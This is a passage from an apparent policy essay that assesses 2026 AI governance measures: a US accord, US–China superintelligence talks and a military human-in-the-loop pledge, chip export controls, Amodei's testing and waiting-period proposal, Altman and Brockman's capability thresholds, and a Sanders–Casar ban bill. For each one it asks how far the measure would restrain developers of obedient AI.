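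Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Even the rule on hacking would do little to restrain a company with obedient AI, because it asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. If a company ordered its model to break into a rival's computers, the break-in would be intended.

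The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They planned a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). The incident channel would help if AI went wrong, but it wouldn't stop either country from using AI that worked.

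At their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The rule would apply however safe the AI was, and it goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. It might prevent a fully automated war, but an officer could approve an AI's plan in seconds, and Bessent described no way to check compliance. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

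The United States and China are still competing over AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it can rent in data centres abroad. Controls like these slow one bloc to preserve the other's lead, whereas a treaty to protect a reflection would have to restrain both. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told the other leaders that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. That position would rule out most of the treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

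Some proposals for American law would restrain safe AI more than others. On 30 November Amodei published an outline that includes independent testing and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A company with aligned AI could expect to pass the tests. But Amodei also suggests that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If the wait applied to every such model, it would slow even a company whose AI was safe.

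The wait would slow development most when progress was fastest. If a company takes six months to develop each generation, a three-month wait cuts its pace by a third. If AI has reduced the time to one month, the same wait cuts its pace by three quarters. But the company could still put its finished models to work in factories and armies. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

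On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards before it crossed each threshold. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports their concern that even AI designed to follow instructions could become hard to control once people no longer understood its decisions. Their proposal would therefore restrain some developers who thought they had solved alignment, but a company with the required safeguards could continue whether or not people had decided what the AI was for.

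Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", so whether the ban would cover an obedient superintelligence would depend on the legal definition. A permanent ban that did cover obedient systems would decide in advance one of the questions a reflection is supposed to answer. The ban would also be an American law, so it would make the United States abstain without requiring China to do the same.
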